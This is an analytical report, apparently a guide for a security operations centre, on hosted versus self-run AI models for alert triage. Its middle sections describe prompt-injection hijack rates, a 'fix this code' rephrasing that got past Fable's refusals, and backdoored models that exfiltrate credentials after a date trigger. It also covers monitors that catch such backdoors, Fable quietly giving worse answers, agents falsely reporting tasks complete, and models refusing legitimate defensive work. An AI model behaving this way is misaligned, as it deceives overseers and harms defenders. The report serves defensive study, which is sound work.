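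A model that helps at the start of an investigation may also refuse later. In October 2026 attackers broke into OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, and stole some of its customers' API keys. SBS's *해킹 방어 돕던 AI, 악성코드 조사 들어가자 "협조 못해"* ("AI that was helping defend against a hack refuses once the malware investigation starts") relays a report by Axios that advanced models helped OpenCode's team at first but began to refuse when the team reached code that might be malicious. Playtech's *Hackerii au atacat un instrument AI folosit de programatori* (2026) ("Hackers attacked an AI tool used by programmers"), which draws on TechCrunch, also reports that safety restrictions hampered the investigation. Both accounts are second-hand and neither gives a number of refusals, but the sequence is consistent with refusals that depend on content.

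When a model refuses a request, a person can rephrase it or do the work herself, but an agent might do neither. Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent could fail silently and report the task as complete. The SOC should therefore configure its software to treat a refusal as an unfinished job for an analyst, never as a reason to close the alert.

A refusal may be evidence of an attack, since alerts from real attacks are more likely to contain attack material. Suppose the invented organisation's assistant refuses 20% of the alerts that come from real attacks and 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it refuses two of the 10 real attacks and about 20 of the 1,990 harmless alerts. About 9% of refused alerts are then real attacks, compared with 0.5% of all alerts. The threshold for isolating a laptop is 1%, so on these figures the SOC should isolate the laptop when the assistant refuses to analyse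 an alert about it. An intruder could trigger needless isolations by planting exploit code in harmless logs, so the limit of five isolations an hour should also apply to refusals.

### Why providers restrict cyber work

Attackers have a good reason to pose as defenders, and it worked in the 2025 espionage campaign. According to Anthropic's report, quoted in Blaze Media's *'Unprecedented': AI company documents startling discovery after thwarting 'sophisticated' cyberattack*, they got Claude's help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and presenting the work as defensive testing. Claude then carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a campaign against about 30 organisations, and the attackers broke into some of them. A model that accepted every claim of authorisation would be easy to misuse.

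This makes the study's odd result easier to understand. Only about 6% of the students' requests mentioned authorisation, presumably because defenders who are busy with an attack rarely stop to explain themselves. If attackers claim authorisation more often than that, the claim is evidence that the user is an attacker, and it is correct for a model to treat the request with more suspicion. This still harms honest defenders, who can't prove they are authorised just by saying so.

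Critics reply that attackers can use another model. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and researcher at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". Hyrax's *DeepSeek Ran 460 Attacks Autonomously. Claude Said No* (2026) describes a supporting case reported by the security researchers Unit 42. The attacker tried Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding agents first, got only peripheral help from them, and then ran the attack with an open-weight model from DeepSeek. The restrictions seem to have made the attacker switch tools, but they didn't prevent the attack.

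The Hugging Face attack is a partial argument for restrictions. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian quotes the company's statement that OpenAI had switched off its safety classifiers and reduced the models' refusals for the test. The attack might have gone differently with the usual safeguards in place, so removing them for everyone would be a mistake. But a model has to judge who is asking from the text of the request, and an attacker can write that text as well as a legitimate user can.

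### Verified-access programmes

Providers have responded with verified-access programmes, in which they vet an organisation and then relax the cyber restrictions for its account. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, recommended this approach in comments to CNA after the Hugging Face incident, calling it "controlled capability allocation".

OpenAI expanded its Daybreak programme on 10 August 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6-Cyber, expands Daybreak initiative with 2 new tiers* describes two levels of access, Blue and Red. IDM describes Anthropic's Project Glasswing as it stood in May.

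| Programme | Who gets in | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Defenders whom OpenAI approves; it recommends this level to most of them | General models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards that block malware analysis, incident response and similar work |
| Daybreak Red | Approved customers with authorised testing to do; the newest model goes only to trusted partners such as CrowdStrike | Models trained for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and confirming that an exploit works |
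| Project Glasswing | 12 named partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and about 40 operators of critical infrastructure | Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic doesn't offer to the public |

The invented organisation should apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers the tasks that models most often refuse. It has little use for Red because its analysts don't develop exploits. It is also too ordinary a company for Glasswing, as IDM describes it. If it buys its assistant from a security vendor, it should ask whose account the requests go through, since its own approval may not apply to the vendor's account.

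None of these accounts includes the waiting time for an ordinary applicant, and the only dates come from two emergencies. OpenAI announced on 21 July that it had admitted Hugging Face, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. OpenCode's co-founder complained publicly about refusals on 18 October, and by 20 October Axios had reported that the company had Daybreak Blue access. Both cases were in the news, and OpenAI's own models had just attacked Hugging Face, so a little-known company may wait longer. Even two days is too long to wait during an attack that spreads in half an hour.

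An organisation should therefore apply for access before it needs it. It should still have a fallback model, a second model tested in advance that takes over when the main one refuses or is unavailable. Lee also says that an exception process does not replace a tested fallback model.

### What leaves the organisation

For the laptop alert, a request to a hosted model could include the employee's name, her computer's address, the programs running on it and the suspicious address it contacted. An agent usually sends more, because each new request tends to repeat the earlier ones and all the search results so far. If it makes six requests per alert, starting at 2 kilobytes and growing by 2 with each search, it sends 42 kilobytes per alert, or 84 megabytes a day for all 2,000 alerts. Within a few months, the provider will have received a fairly complete description of the organisation's machines,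 staff and weak points.

Requests sent during an incident are more sensitive, since the logs in them may include passwords that still work. A filter can remove names and passwords before a request leaves, but only those it recognises. At Hugging Face, the plain search found a quarter of the secrets, so a filter that worked the same way would have let the other three quarters through in encrypted form. A model that decoded them on a provider's server would have exposed them there. It is safer to revoke every password that might appear in the logs before sending them. The SOC will have to do this anyway, but it takes time.

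How the provider handles this data depends on the contract. The head of the SOC needs to know how long the provider keeps requests and answers, whether it trains models on them, in which countries it stores them, and when its staff may read them. She should also ask whether requests flagged by the provider's safety systems are kept longer than others. Anthropic could map the 2025 espionage campaign after discovering it, so it must have kept some record of the attackers' requests. A SOC's forensic requests look much like an attacker's, so they may be the ones a provider is most likely to flag and keep.

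Some providers promise in their contracts to delete requests immediately. The SOC should check that such a promise still applies under a verified-access programme, since a provider that has relaxed its refusals has more reason to keep records. The SOC needs a model it runs itself for material that must not leave the organisation under any terms, such as evidence in a criminal case.

### When the provider changes or withdraws the model

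A provider can also answer a request with a different model from the one the customer chose. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* quotes Anthropic's explanation of how Claude Fable 5 does this. When a classifier detects a cybersecurity request, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, handles it, and Anthropic tells the user. A SOC that chose Fable for its ability would therefore get Opus for some of its hardest requests. Some of the work Hugging Face sent to Fable may also have gone to Opus.

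Fable also had safeguards that didn't notify the user. Fortune (2026) reports that a paragraph in Fable's 319-page system card, the document in which Anthropic describes a model's safety, disclosed that the model would quietly give worse answers to requests about advanced AI development. Researchers and developers objected within hours of the release. Few SOCs work on advanced AI development, but the case shows that a customer can't always tell from an answer whether the model could have given a better one. The SOC's software should record which model the provider names in each answer, and repeating a fixed set of test alerts can reveal changes that the provider doesn't announce.

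In June 2026, customers lost all access to Fable 5. Less than a week after the model's release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. *Feds freaked over Fable 5 after simple 'fix this code' prompt* reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to make sure it complied, so even customers with only American staff lost access.

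The reason was reportedly unrelated to how most customers used the models. Katie Moussouris, a security expert with whom Anthropic shared the underlying report, says researchers gave Fable code with known vulnerabilities and asked it to review the code for security issues. Fable refused, but it complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and through several more steps they obtained scripts that tested the repairs. Willison (2026) thinks it absurd to ban a model for this, since repairing code is what coding models are for. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thezvi suggests the order may reflect a worry that an attacker could have the model repair somebody else's code, compare the two versions to find the vulnerability, and exploit it. He considers this a weak argument, because other available models repaired the same code.

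Whoever is right, a SOC that depended on Fable could not have prevented the suspension. Vetting would not have helped, because the order concerned nationality and the shutdown applied to everyone. The suspension lasted about five weeks at most, since Hugging Face's responders could try Fable again in mid-July. At 2,000 alerts a day, the invented organisation would have had to triage up to 70,000 alerts without its main model.

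The theft of an API key can have the same effect on a single customer. In the OpenCode case, Anthropic and Google blocked the keys that they believed the attackers had taken. This protected the owners, some of whom had reported unauthorised bills of more than $1,000, but it also cut off any software that used those keys. If an intruder steals the SOC's key, the provider should block it, and the assistant will stop in the middle of the incident. A spare key, kept away from the systems the assistant works on, would let the SOC restart the assistant within minutes.

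Retirement is more predictable than suspension because providers normally announce it in advance, but it happens often enough to affect staffing. OpenAI's main model for verified defenders was GPT-5.5 in May 2026 and GPT-5.6 Sol by August. A provider may keep the older model available for a while, but a SOC that adopts each replacement at this pace has to repeat its tests about four times a year. A new model may have a different miss rate and refuse different requests, even if the provider describes it as an improvement.

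## Self-run models: control, cost and hidden faults

A self-run model is stored as files on the organisation's own disks and stays the same until the operator replaces it, so the SOC can test it once and retest only when upgrading. The passwords and staff names in the SOC's requests never leave the organisation's machines, and no provider can filter a request or suspend the account.

The licence determines how far this control extends. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face's responders switched to, under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, copy and modify it. NVIDIA's *GLM-5.2*, a catalogue page for a packaged version, lists no regional limits. Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A lawyer should read its terms before an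 organisation uses the model.

A self-run model may still refuse requests, because some refusals come from its training. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, sent 30 openly malicious requests to GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of them but never refused in ten exploit-writing tasks that had no malicious framing, which is roughly what a SOC needs. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, sometimes refused to work out what a compiled program does, but the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) got past this by repeating the request.

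An operator who keeps the same version also keeps its weaknesses, because nobody else will update the model. Its developer may also stop publishing new versions. SemiAnalysis' *GLM-5.2* lists the successor, GLM-5.3, as announced but with its weights not yet released, so operators had to wait.

### How much memory GLM-5.2 needs

A model runs quickly only if all its parameters fit in the memory of the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the calculations. The memory needed for the parameters alone is:

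**memory in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8**

GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters according to Z.ai's download page, *GLM-5*, and 753 billion according to NVIDIA. At about 750 billion parameters and 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 750 × 4 ÷ 8 = 375 GB. The table compares GLM-5.2 with a small model of 30 billion parameters and with Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion according to Anzen Research, a group that audits AI models.

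| Bits per parameter | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | A 30-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,500 GB | 5,600 GB | 60 GB |
| 8 | 750 GB | 2,800 GB | 30 GB |
| 4 | 375 GB | 1,400 GB | 15 GB |

NVIDIA's H200, a common data-centre GPU, has 141 GB of memory. Three H200s could barely hold GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, but the model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and that amount grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests. Four H200s have 564 GB, which leaves a reasonable margin. At 8 bits, an operator would normally use a server with eight H200s, which have 1,128 GB in total. Kimi K3 doesn't fit on that server even at 4 bits.

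Storing each parameter in fewer bits makes it less precise, which can make the answers worse. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits and reproduced Z.ai's published scores on two benchmarks, so 8 bits seems safe. That check doesn't cover 4 bits, so the SOC should test the version it will use.

GLM-5.2 uses only about 40 billion of its parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word). It still needs memory for all of them, but it runs much faster than its size suggests. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure says that four "sparks" are enough, presumably meaning NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a desktop computer with 128 GB of memory. The model's parameters take up 375 GB, which fits into the four machines' combined 512 GB. But each token requires reading about 20 GB of parameters, and four Sparks together can read about 1,100 GB per second, so a single request gets at most 55 tokens per second. If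 the invented organisation's assistant writes 3,000 tokens per alert, it needs an average of 70 tokens per second all day. Four Sparks might manage one investigation, but they would probably fall behind on triage.

### Renting, owning or using a smaller model

Suppose the invented organisation can rent an H200 for $3 an hour. Eight cost $24 an hour, or about $210,000 a year if they run continuously. A similar server costs $400,000 to buy and lasts four years. Power, space and repairs add $60,000 a year, so owning it costs $160,000 a year. Owning is cheaper if the SOC uses the server for more than 160,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 6,700 hours a year, or about 76% of the time. Renting the server as a fallback for 100 hours of incidents a year costs only $2,400, but the cloud company must have one free when the SOC needs it.

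Both options cost far more than paying per token. The assistant's 84 megabytes of daily requests are about 21 million tokens, at four characters each, and its answers add another 6 million. In May 2026 CAISI listed DeepSeek V4 Pro at $1.74 per million input tokens and $3.48 per million output tokens. At those prices, the year's triage would cost about $21,000, a tenth of the price of the rented server. A hosting company can charge so little because it shares its GPUs among many customers, whereas the organisation's own server would be idle much of the time.

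The low prices of open-weight models can therefore mislead an organisation that plans to run one itself. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a 100-million-token test run cost $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use the developers' prices for hosted access, which an organisation can't match if it uses only half of its server's capacity.

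Running a model in-house also takes staff time. Half an engineer's time might cost $80,000 a year, more than the electricity. In *The safety penalty*, an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, Bianco (2026) argues that most security teams can't realistically build and run frontier-class models themselves because of the computing, talent and research required. He is right about building them, but a team that downloads GLM-5.2 doesn't have to pay for the research. On the invented figures, running one is expensive but affordable for a company that would lose $500,000 in one login outage.

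A model with 30 billion parameters would fit on a single workstation GPU, and the university SOC described earlier ran its assistant on one computer. This saves enough to make a small model worth trying for simple, repetitive work, such as turning lookup results into a short report. Such a model is much less likely to handle encrypted attack traffic well. A SOC could also keep a small model running permanently for material that must stay in-house, and rent a large one only during incidents.

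### Security work that the provider used to do

A SOC that runs its own model has to secure the server, fix flaws in its software and watch for misuse, all of which a hosted provider would otherwise do. The serving software, which loads the model and answers requests, needs particular care because it handles logs full of secrets. GLM-5.2 requires fairly recent versions of this software. vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a set of installation instructions for one popular serving program, specifies version 0.23.0 or later. An organisation that usually waits a year before installing new software can't do so with GLM-5.2.

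The published examples are meant for trying the model out and aren't secure enough for a SOC. One command on *GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's page on Hugging Face, makes the server accept connections on every network interface, and the accompanying sample request contains no password. If an analyst copied both onto an office machine, anyone on the same network might be able to use the model. The command also fetches the newest version of the serving software, so the assistant's behaviour could change even if the model doesn't. The SOC should specify an exact version of the serving software, require a key for each user, and block the server from the internet.

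Insiders could also misuse the model. An employee could ask GLM-5.2 to write an exploit for the payroll system, and judging by CAISI's results, it would probably comply. UK AISI notes that developers can't monitor or ban users once they have published a model's weights. But the organisation running the model controls access to its own copy, so it can record every request and review the unusual ones. Someone other than the server's administrator should keep those records, since the administrator is the insider best placed to delete them.

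### Checking that the files are genuine

A downloaded model could contain malicious code. Some older file formats can run a program when opened, and some models come with their own code, which the operator must allow to run. The malicious dataset that let the intruder into Hugging Face worked in a similar way. Operators should prefer formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, and open any new model on an isolated machine first.

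The operator can also check that nobody has altered the files since they were published. She computes a hash of each file, a short string that changes if even one bit of the file changes, and compares it with the developer's hash. Z.ai publishes GLM-5.2 on both Hugging Face and the Chinese site ModelScope, so she can compare the two copies. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with its public models, but a second source would help if somebody replaced the files on one site.

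Compressed versions are harder to check. Z.ai offers GLM-5.2 at 16 and 8 bits. Four days after its release, the Hugging Face user mmangkad (2026) published *GLM-5.2-NVFP4*, a 4-bit version. Its description uses much the same wording as NVIDIA's catalogue page, so a hurried reader might mistake it for an official NVIDIA release. There is no reason to think this copy is malicious. But compression changes every file, so its hashes can't match Z.ai's, and anyone who runs it has to trust whoever compressed it. An organisation that wants a 4-bit model can avoid relying on that trust by compressing Z.ai's files itself.

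### How far open-weight models lag

In July 2026, UK AISI compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with earlier closed models. On 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as a model released five months before it. In the 32-step simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

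UK AISI puts the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. This seems to understate how far V4-Pro lags, since it did worse in the simulated attack than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and wasn't among the best models at cyber tasks. However, UK AISI treats the simulations as weaker evidence because it used only a few.

UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results. Estimates of how far a model trails the frontier can vary with the benchmarks used. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind across five fields, including software engineering and mathematics, while DeepSeek's own choice of benchmarks had suggested about two months. UK AISI also says that its results don't show whether open-weight models will match the large improvements in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

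The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, published in July and August 2026, found that Kimi K3 still trailed the most capable US models. On the same simulated attack, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Kimi K3 did not take full control of the target program in any of 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the leading models did so in about 20.

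These comparisons don't reflect the provider's restrictions, because the institutes tested the US models with their outside safeguards switched off, which an ordinary customer can't arrange. The tests also measure skill at attacking, so choosing a self-run model for triage because of the four-month figure would be the kind of inference that UK AISI warns against.

The gap also widens the longer the organisation keeps the same version. A model that was 4 to 7 months behind closed models at its release will be 16 to 19 months behind a year later, if they keep improving at the same pace. This could matter a lot for analysing new malware, though it matters little for summarising firewall records.

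### How often agents obey planted instructions

Models differ more in their resistance to prompt injection than one would expect from their general ability. In September 2025 CAISI reported that agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as agents using US frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their data. In CAISI's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole users' login details. R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models tested.

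GLM-5.2 did much better in CAISI's tests the following July. The evaluators put attacks into emails, calendar entries and documents, choosing the most effective of 31 public attacks for each model. None hijacked GLM-5.2. In a second test, an automated system kept devising new attacks, and GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed US ones. This test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering it.

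Part of the remaining gap may come from external safeguards, which CAISI left on for the closed models but did not add to the open-weight ones, to match how most people run them. A SOC could put its own filter in front of GLM-5.2, but nobody has shown that this would close the gap.

A public competition covered more models, 13 in all. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses about 272,000 attempts to hijack them. An attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it in its reply to the user. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's closed model Gemini 2.5 Pro. The open-weight Kimi K2 was in between, at 4.8%.

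The researchers then ran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The attacks succeeded 53% of the time against the open-weight Qwen3 VL, 51% against Amazon's closed Nova 1 Premier and 2.5% against Opus 4.5. Open-weight models generally did worse, even though they included SecAlign-70B, which Meta had trained specifically to resist prompt injection. Some of the paper's authors work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Meta and were assessing their own companies' models. But the contestants didn't know which model they were attacking, which reduces the risk of favouritism.

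The percentages are also not the share of a SOC's alerts that would go wrong. Contestants could see the agent's earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to provoke, and a real attacker would know less. On the other hand, a real attacker can try many times. If attempts were independent, 20 attempts at 4.8% each would succeed at least once with probability

**1 − 0.952²⁰ ≈ 0.63**

or 63%. At 0.5% each, the probability is still about 10%. Choosing a more resistant model therefore helps a lot, but the SOC must assume that some planted instruction will eventually work and limit what the agent can do.

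Open weights also let an attacker who knows that a SOC uses GLM-5.2 download the model, test thousands of planted messages in private, and send only the one that works. With a hosted model, the provider might notice the attempts. The SOC should therefore avoid advertising which model it uses, and give the model instructions that differ from the published examples.

### Behaviour hidden in the weights

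A model can also misbehave without any planted message if someone has trained it to. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) built such models to see whether anyone would notice. They trained two small open-weight models further to work normally until the date in their instructions reached a chosen year. After that, on at least 99.6% of requests, the models did the job but also tried to send the user's credentials to an outside address. Their replies mentioned only the legitimate work.

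Ordinary testing missed this. The larger of the two models scored about the same as the original on average across 18 benchmarks. A benchmark run before the chosen year tests only the normal behaviour. For the same reason, a SOC's own trial can't rule out a hidden trigger, however many alerts it covers, unless one of them contains the trigger.

Watching the model's actions worked better. The researchers used a small classifier to screen every tool call, and a second language model to judge whether the user's request justified the suspicious ones. Together they caught every attempted theft and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate calls. But every theft used the same command, so this result shows only that the monitor reliably detects one attack. The false alarms would also take time to check. If the invented organisation's assistant makes five searches per alert, or 10,000 a day, the monitor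 would wrongly flag about 173. At two minutes each, these would take up nearly six of the analysts' 57 hours.

An easier precaution is to make the theft impossible by cutting the model's server off from the internet and letting the agent call only a fixed list of search functions. A hidden instruction to upload passwords will then fail, and the alerts with real searches in them will need much less checking.

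Anyone who has the weights can also search them for hidden behaviour. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises the results of a Microsoft scanner that tries to reconstruct the trigger for such behaviour. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed hidden response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With only 13 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. The largest model in the test had 14 billion parameters, while GLM-5.2 has more than 50 times as many.

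If the scanner worked equally well on GLM-5.2, a clean result would lower a suspected 1% chance of a hidden trigger to about 0.12%. This is useful but far from proof, especially as the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context or are designed to evade it.

Another method looks for inputs that resemble the trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a seven-billion-parameter model that turns hostile when a prompt begins with a particular deployment marker. The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest among its candidate triggers, but none of them set off the hostile behaviour. An investigator would still have to recognise the pattern in these phrases, which is harder without already knowing the trigger.

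The most worrying hidden behaviour for a SOC would be dismissing real alerts. Someone could train a model to call any alert harmless if the log contains a certain ordinary-looking file name. The model would make no forbidden tool call and send nothing outside, so neither a monitor nor a blocked internet connection would stop it. A second model from a different developer is unlikely to share the trigger, so having both models read alerts about the most important systems would give some protection.

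### Which risks come from a Chinese developer

Resistance to planted instructions seems to depend mainly on how the developer trained the model. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, resisted all the public attacks, while half of those tried on the American Nova 1 Premier succeeded. All the leading open-weight models discussed here come from Chinese companies, so problems that any open-weight model could have may be wrongly attributed to a model's origin. CAISI's comparison of DeepSeek with US models doesn't separate the effects of origin from those of open weights.

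Censorship is more clearly linked to a model's origin. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Such censorship would hardly affect the laptop alert, but it could distort a summary of Chinese-language reports about a hacking group with links to the government. The SOC should give that work to another model.

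A model's origin also affects who might have a motive to plant hidden behaviour in it. A government could pressure a developer to do so, and an organisation that such a government would want to spy on has more reason to worry than a furniture shop. CAISI's evaluation of GLM-5.2 doesn't include a search for hidden triggers, so the model's good results on prompt injection don't rule them out. Customers' contracts or procurement rules may also exclude Chinese models, regardless of test results.

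CAISI has a political role as well as a technical one. Its DeepSeek announcement quotes the US Commerce Secretary calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's favourable findings on GLM-5.2 are therefore more convincing than they would be from Z.ai, but its criticisms are worth checking against independent evaluations where these exist.

Other risks have little to do with China. A stranger can tamper with a compressed copy of an American model just as easily, and an exposed server is dangerous whichever model it runs. Using Z.ai's hosted service would send the data to a Chinese company, but running GLM-5.2 in-house avoids that.

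### Between hosted and self-run

An organisation can get some of the benefits of a self-run model without buying GPUs. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on rented cloud machines, using the downloaded weights instead of Z.ai's service. The table compares this arrangement with the alternatives.

| Arrangement | Who handles the data? | Who can block or withdraw the model? | Who maintains the software? |
|---|---|---|---|
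| Open-weight model on a shared hosting service | The hosting company | The hosting company, though others may offer the same model | The hosting company |
| Open-weight model on a private cloud, managed by a vendor | The vendor and the cloud company | Either company, by ending the service | The vendor |
| Open-weight model on a private cloud, managed by the SOC | The cloud company, on whose machines it sits | The cloud company, by ending the rental | The SOC |
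| Open-weight model on the organisation's own machines | The organisation | Nobody outside | The SOC |

A shared hosting service solves the problems of cost and hardware, and the SOC can move to another host if one withdraws the model. But the SOC's data still leaves its own systems. The host may also add its own filters or use a more heavily compressed version of the model. CAISI warns that tests of a hosted copy may give different results from CAISI's own tests, especially on security. The SOC needs to test the service it will use, even if it has already tested the weights.

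A SOC that runs the model in a private cloud it manages avoids the provider's filters and keeps the same model version. The data leaves the building, but it goes to a company that may already store the organisation's email. If the SOC has no engineer to spare, a vendor can maintain the model. The contract should then forbid the vendor to filter forensic requests or change the model without notice. If the SOC wants to manage the model itself, NVIDIA's packaged version of GLM-5.2 reduces the installation work.

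A private cloud also has an advantage over the organisation's own machines during an attack. If an intruder controls the company network, the SOC may have to disconnect the server that runs its assistant, or stop trusting the assistant's output. A model in a separate cloud account, with separate passwords, can keep working.

To use a rented machine as a fallback, the SOC has to prepare it in advance. Copying the model's 375 GB of files over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes 50 minutes, and the average intruder now reaches other machines in 29 minutes. The SOC should therefore store the files in the same cloud as the GPUs, reserve the capacity if it can, and practise starting the model. If even a few minutes' delay is too long, it has to pay for a rented machine that is always running, or keep a smaller model on a machine it owns.

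## Testing candidates and choosing a main model and a fallback

The head of the SOC might now be considering a large hosted model, a cheaper hosted one, and an open-weight model on rented machines. Published scores for these models mostly measure hacking or programming. A few studies have tested triage and investigation directly, and they suggest that the instructions and tools around a model can matter as much as the model. These studies don't show which candidate she should choose, but they are a good guide to what her own test should look for.

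### A benchmark of 1,247 alerts

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALERT-BENCH, which replays four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM. The assistant receives one alert, decides what to search for, and then passes the alert on or closes it. Of the 1,247 alerts, 225 came from a staged attack. The researchers tested five common agent designs, all running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025.

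| Design | How it works | Real attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40% |
| ReAct | Reads each result before choosing the next search | 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Runs three separate investigations and takes a majority vote | 54% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own decision | 51% |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then asks itself checking questions | 70% |

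The simplest design did best and used about 5,000 tokens per alert, against 33,000 for the worst.

The agents often treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches found nothing, but only 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. An empty result may just mean that the agent searched for the wrong name or the wrong hour. (Attacks that leave few traces are also harder to recognise, so empty searches may not explain the whole difference.)

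Asking an agent to check its own work made the results worse. Self-Refine corrected 16 wrong decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, while Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. The agents also did not consistently search harder before closing an alert than before passing it on, even though people may never look at a closed alert again.

The researchers then designed a system called AIDA to avoid these failures. One agent searches the logs and reaches a verdict. A second agent, which can't see the first one's reasoning, looks for faults in the verdict, and a third makes the final decision or asks for more evidence. Closing an alert requires either positive evidence that it is harmless or a thorough search. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attacks, wrongly escalated about 1.2% of the harmless alerts, and cost $0.11 per alert.

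This is a huge improvement, but the debate between agents may have contributed little to it. On a subset of 300 alerts, the first agent working alone missed 4 of the 54 attacks, as many as the full system, and used less than a fifth of the tokens. It raised five false alarms, while the full system raised one. Its instructions may explain much of its success. They included warnings that a missed attack is far worse than a false alarm, and that an alert about scanning may itself contain the only evidence of an attack. That advice suits this benchmark very well, because 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from someone scanning a website.

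Those 220 alerts also came from two detection rules, neither of which fired on anything harmless in the sample. A one-line script that escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts and raised no false alarms, a better result than AIDA's. Nobody would have known to write that script in advance, and on an ordinary website the same rules would also fire on harmless errors. But AIDA's score is weak evidence of how well it detects other attacks. It missed four of the five attack alerts that didn't involve web scanning, including one of the two in which the attacker gained administrator rights. AIDA did better in a second scenario from the same collection of datasets, where it caught 19 of 20 attack alerts.

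Replacing GPT-4.1 with open-weight models gave very uneven results. On the 300-alert subset, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 missed 4 of the 54 attacks, the same number as GPT-4.1. The 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS missed 21, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 missed 49. A small self-hosted model may therefore be good enough for triage, but a SOC can't choose one by its size.

### Tests of longer investigations

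Cisco Talos' *Choose your fighter* compares 66 combinations of model and reasoning effort (how long a model works on a problem before answering) on a larger task. Cisco's security researchers gave OpenAI and Anthropic models 80,054 log records from an artificial company network. Each model had to rate from 0 to 100 how likely the logs were to be synthetic. Four copies with different roles, such as threat hunter, made up a panel, and the researchers planned five panels for each combination. These are some of the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models:

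| Model and effort | Median score | Range | Minutes per panel | Cost per panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol, Ultra | 96.25 | 95 to 98 | 34 | $55.48 |
| Sol, High | 87.25 | 70.25 to 89.5 | 17 | $28.58 |
| Sol, Low | 73 | 57.25 to 77.5 | 6 | $5.45 |
| Luna, Low | 58.25 | 46 to 74 | 3 | $0.39 |

All the logs were synthetic, so a model that called every log synthetic would have scored 100. The scores may therefore partly measure how readily a model suspects a log is synthetic, rather than how well it can tell synthetic logs from real ones.

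A SOC has to test the combination of model, effort and instructions that it will use. At its highest effort, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 returned 15 of 29 answers in the wrong format. Safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts with Fable, even though the account was in Anthropic's verified-access scheme, the Cyber Verification Program. More effort sometimes made the answers worse, and Luna's score fell with every increase. Results also varied by role, with a median of 43 for threat hunters and 31 for detection engineers.

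The agent in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) had less freedom. The model chose from four prepared searches, could write one more, and always added a keyword search. Further calls to the model summarised the results and gave a verdict, with "uncertain" as one option. The verdicts were significantly more accurate than those of the same models without this procedure. The researchers ran each of four models 100 times, but always on the same invented alert, with one half-hour of logs from an attack and another from a quiet period. The repetition shows how consistently a model handles those two cases, but gives no evidence about how it would handle others.

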